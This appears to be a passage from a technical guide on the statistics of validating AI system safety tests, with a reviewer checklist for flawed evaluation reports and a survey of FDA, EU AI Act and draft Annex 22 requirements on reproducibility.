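If a team reports "no failures in 300 trials" and the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. The result does not establish a rate of zero, or even of 0.5%. If the 300 trials were 60 prompts with five seeds each, and the five answers to a prompt always agreed, the team really had 60 trials and the limit is 4.9%. The limit also rises if the judge misses unsafe answers. If it catches 90% of them, a 1% limit on flagged answers becomes a 1.1% limit on unsafe ones.

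Requiring zero failures can also reject a good system. A system that fails on one trial in a thousand has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 trials. A plan that runs 473 trials and allows one failure gives the same assurance that the failure rate is below 1%, and that system would pass it 92% of the time. The team has to choose between the plans before testing starts. If it runs 300 trials, sees one failure and only then extends the test to 473, the system has two ways to pass, which weakens the assurance.

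The calculation applies only when the trials are drawn from the same source as future inputs. For example, 300 refusals of plainly worded requests do not establish an upper bound on the failure rate for disguised requests.

### Checks for a reviewer

Most of these faults leave a trace in the published numbers.

| Fault | Sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| One seed | a single score with no measure of spread | results from at least ten seeds |
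| Interval computed over seeds only | an interval far narrower than the number of prompts allows | an interval that includes the choice of prompts |
| Threshold tuned on the test data | a false positive rate exactly on target on every test set | the calibration prompts and the date the team froze the threshold |
| Model named without its access route | a model name with no service, version or date | all three, with the settings that the service accepted |
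| Selected runs | gaps in the seed numbers, or a "best" score with no average | a list of every run |
| Dropped items | a percentage that the stated number of prompts cannot produce | raw counts and reasons for exclusions |
| Hosted model tested once | answers that all come from one session | a repeat on another day |

The second check takes one line of arithmetic. The standard error in the running example is 2.1 points, so if a team reports a recall of 90% ± 0.3, the ± 0.3 leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, no matter how many seeds the team ran.

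A false positive rate that exactly matches its target is weaker evidence. In the running example, a frozen threshold produces exactly eight false alarms on 800 new benign prompts about 10% of the time. One exact match therefore means little, but three matches in three results would happen by chance only once in a thousand times. Recall on 200 prompts can only change in steps of half a percentage point, so no single complete run can give 87.3%. Such a figure may have an innocent explanation, such as averaging over several runs, but the report should explain it.

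The check on access routes comes from Suzuki, who found that Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much more when accessed through one service than through another. He concludes that recording only the model's name does not identify the system the team validated.

### What regulators ask for

According to Suzuki's review of medical device rules, no regulation currently requires an AI system to return identical bytes. Several require evidence that results are consistent, and one European draft goes further.

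The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic records under a rule called Part 11. As Suzuki quotes it, the rule requires companies to validate their electronic record systems for "accuracy, reliability, consistent intended performance" and the ability to detect altered records. It predates language models, and the FDA has enforced it selectively since 2003. A separate quality rule requires device makers to validate the software in their quality systems for its intended use and revalidate it when it changes. Neither rule specifies a number of reruns or an acceptable rate of disagreement between them.

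The FDA's guidance on AI inside medical devices is more direct, but its main document, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is a draft and not yet binding. According to the FDA Law Blog's *AI May Make Your Device More Efficient* (2025), the draft says validation should include an evaluation of repeatability and reproducibility "when feasible and appropriate". Suzuki takes reproducibility in the draft to include agreement across days, loads and machines.

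Generative models complicate this because developers may intend them to give variable outputs for the same inputs, as an FDA summary on such devices acknowledges. In 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither draft nor final guidance. Its comment period ran until 19 October 2026, according to the FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*. Suzuki reports that the discussion paper and a draft from Japan's device regulator both list reproducibility across repeated runs among the properties to evaluate.

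The EU's AI Act deals with consistency in one clause of Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must also state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. On a plain reading, the clause covers the level of performance rather than individual outputs. A system could therefore comply even if its answers vary, as long as its accuracy stays the same, but might not comply if it repeats the same mistakes on every run. The Act leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. The article applies from 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

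The draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22*, an addition to the European rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines, has the strictest wording. PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectorates, and the European Commission held a joint consultation on the draft in 2025. For critical uses, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft permits only models that give identical outputs for identical inputs, and it rules out large language models.

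That boundary does not quite match how the systems behave. The draft excludes language models, yet one with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels can return identical outputs while its configuration stays fixed. An ordinary classifier makes no random draws, but its scores can change with the batch, so a manufacturer would have to test whether it qualifies.

The draft's testing rules are useful well beyond medicine because they prevent most of the ways a system could pass by luck. An expert in the process must define the acceptance criteria. Before testing starts, the company must approve these criteria and a plan that describes each step and how to calculate the metrics. The test set and each subgroup in it must be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. The company must record which data it used for testing, when, and how many times. It must also investigate and justify every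 failure to meet the criteria, every departure from the plan and every omission of test data. However, the draft gives no figure for adequate confidence, so a company could still choose a rule that passes a borderline model half the time.

In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an error that requiring identical outputs would not have caught. A client's tool for assessing the risk of manufacturing incidents rated every incident at one site as low or medium, because its training data came from a different kind of site. Each rating looked plausible to the person who approved it, and reviewers noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of ratings.

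The final annex may not keep the ban on language models. The consultation drew about 1,300 comments, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has been reconsidering the ban. EMA's notice for a workshop in June and July 2026, *Good manufacturing practice*, includes the questions of how the annex could accommodate probabilistic models and what evidence would justify relying on guardrails. As of 4 November 2026 the annex was still a draft, with a final version expected by the end of the year.
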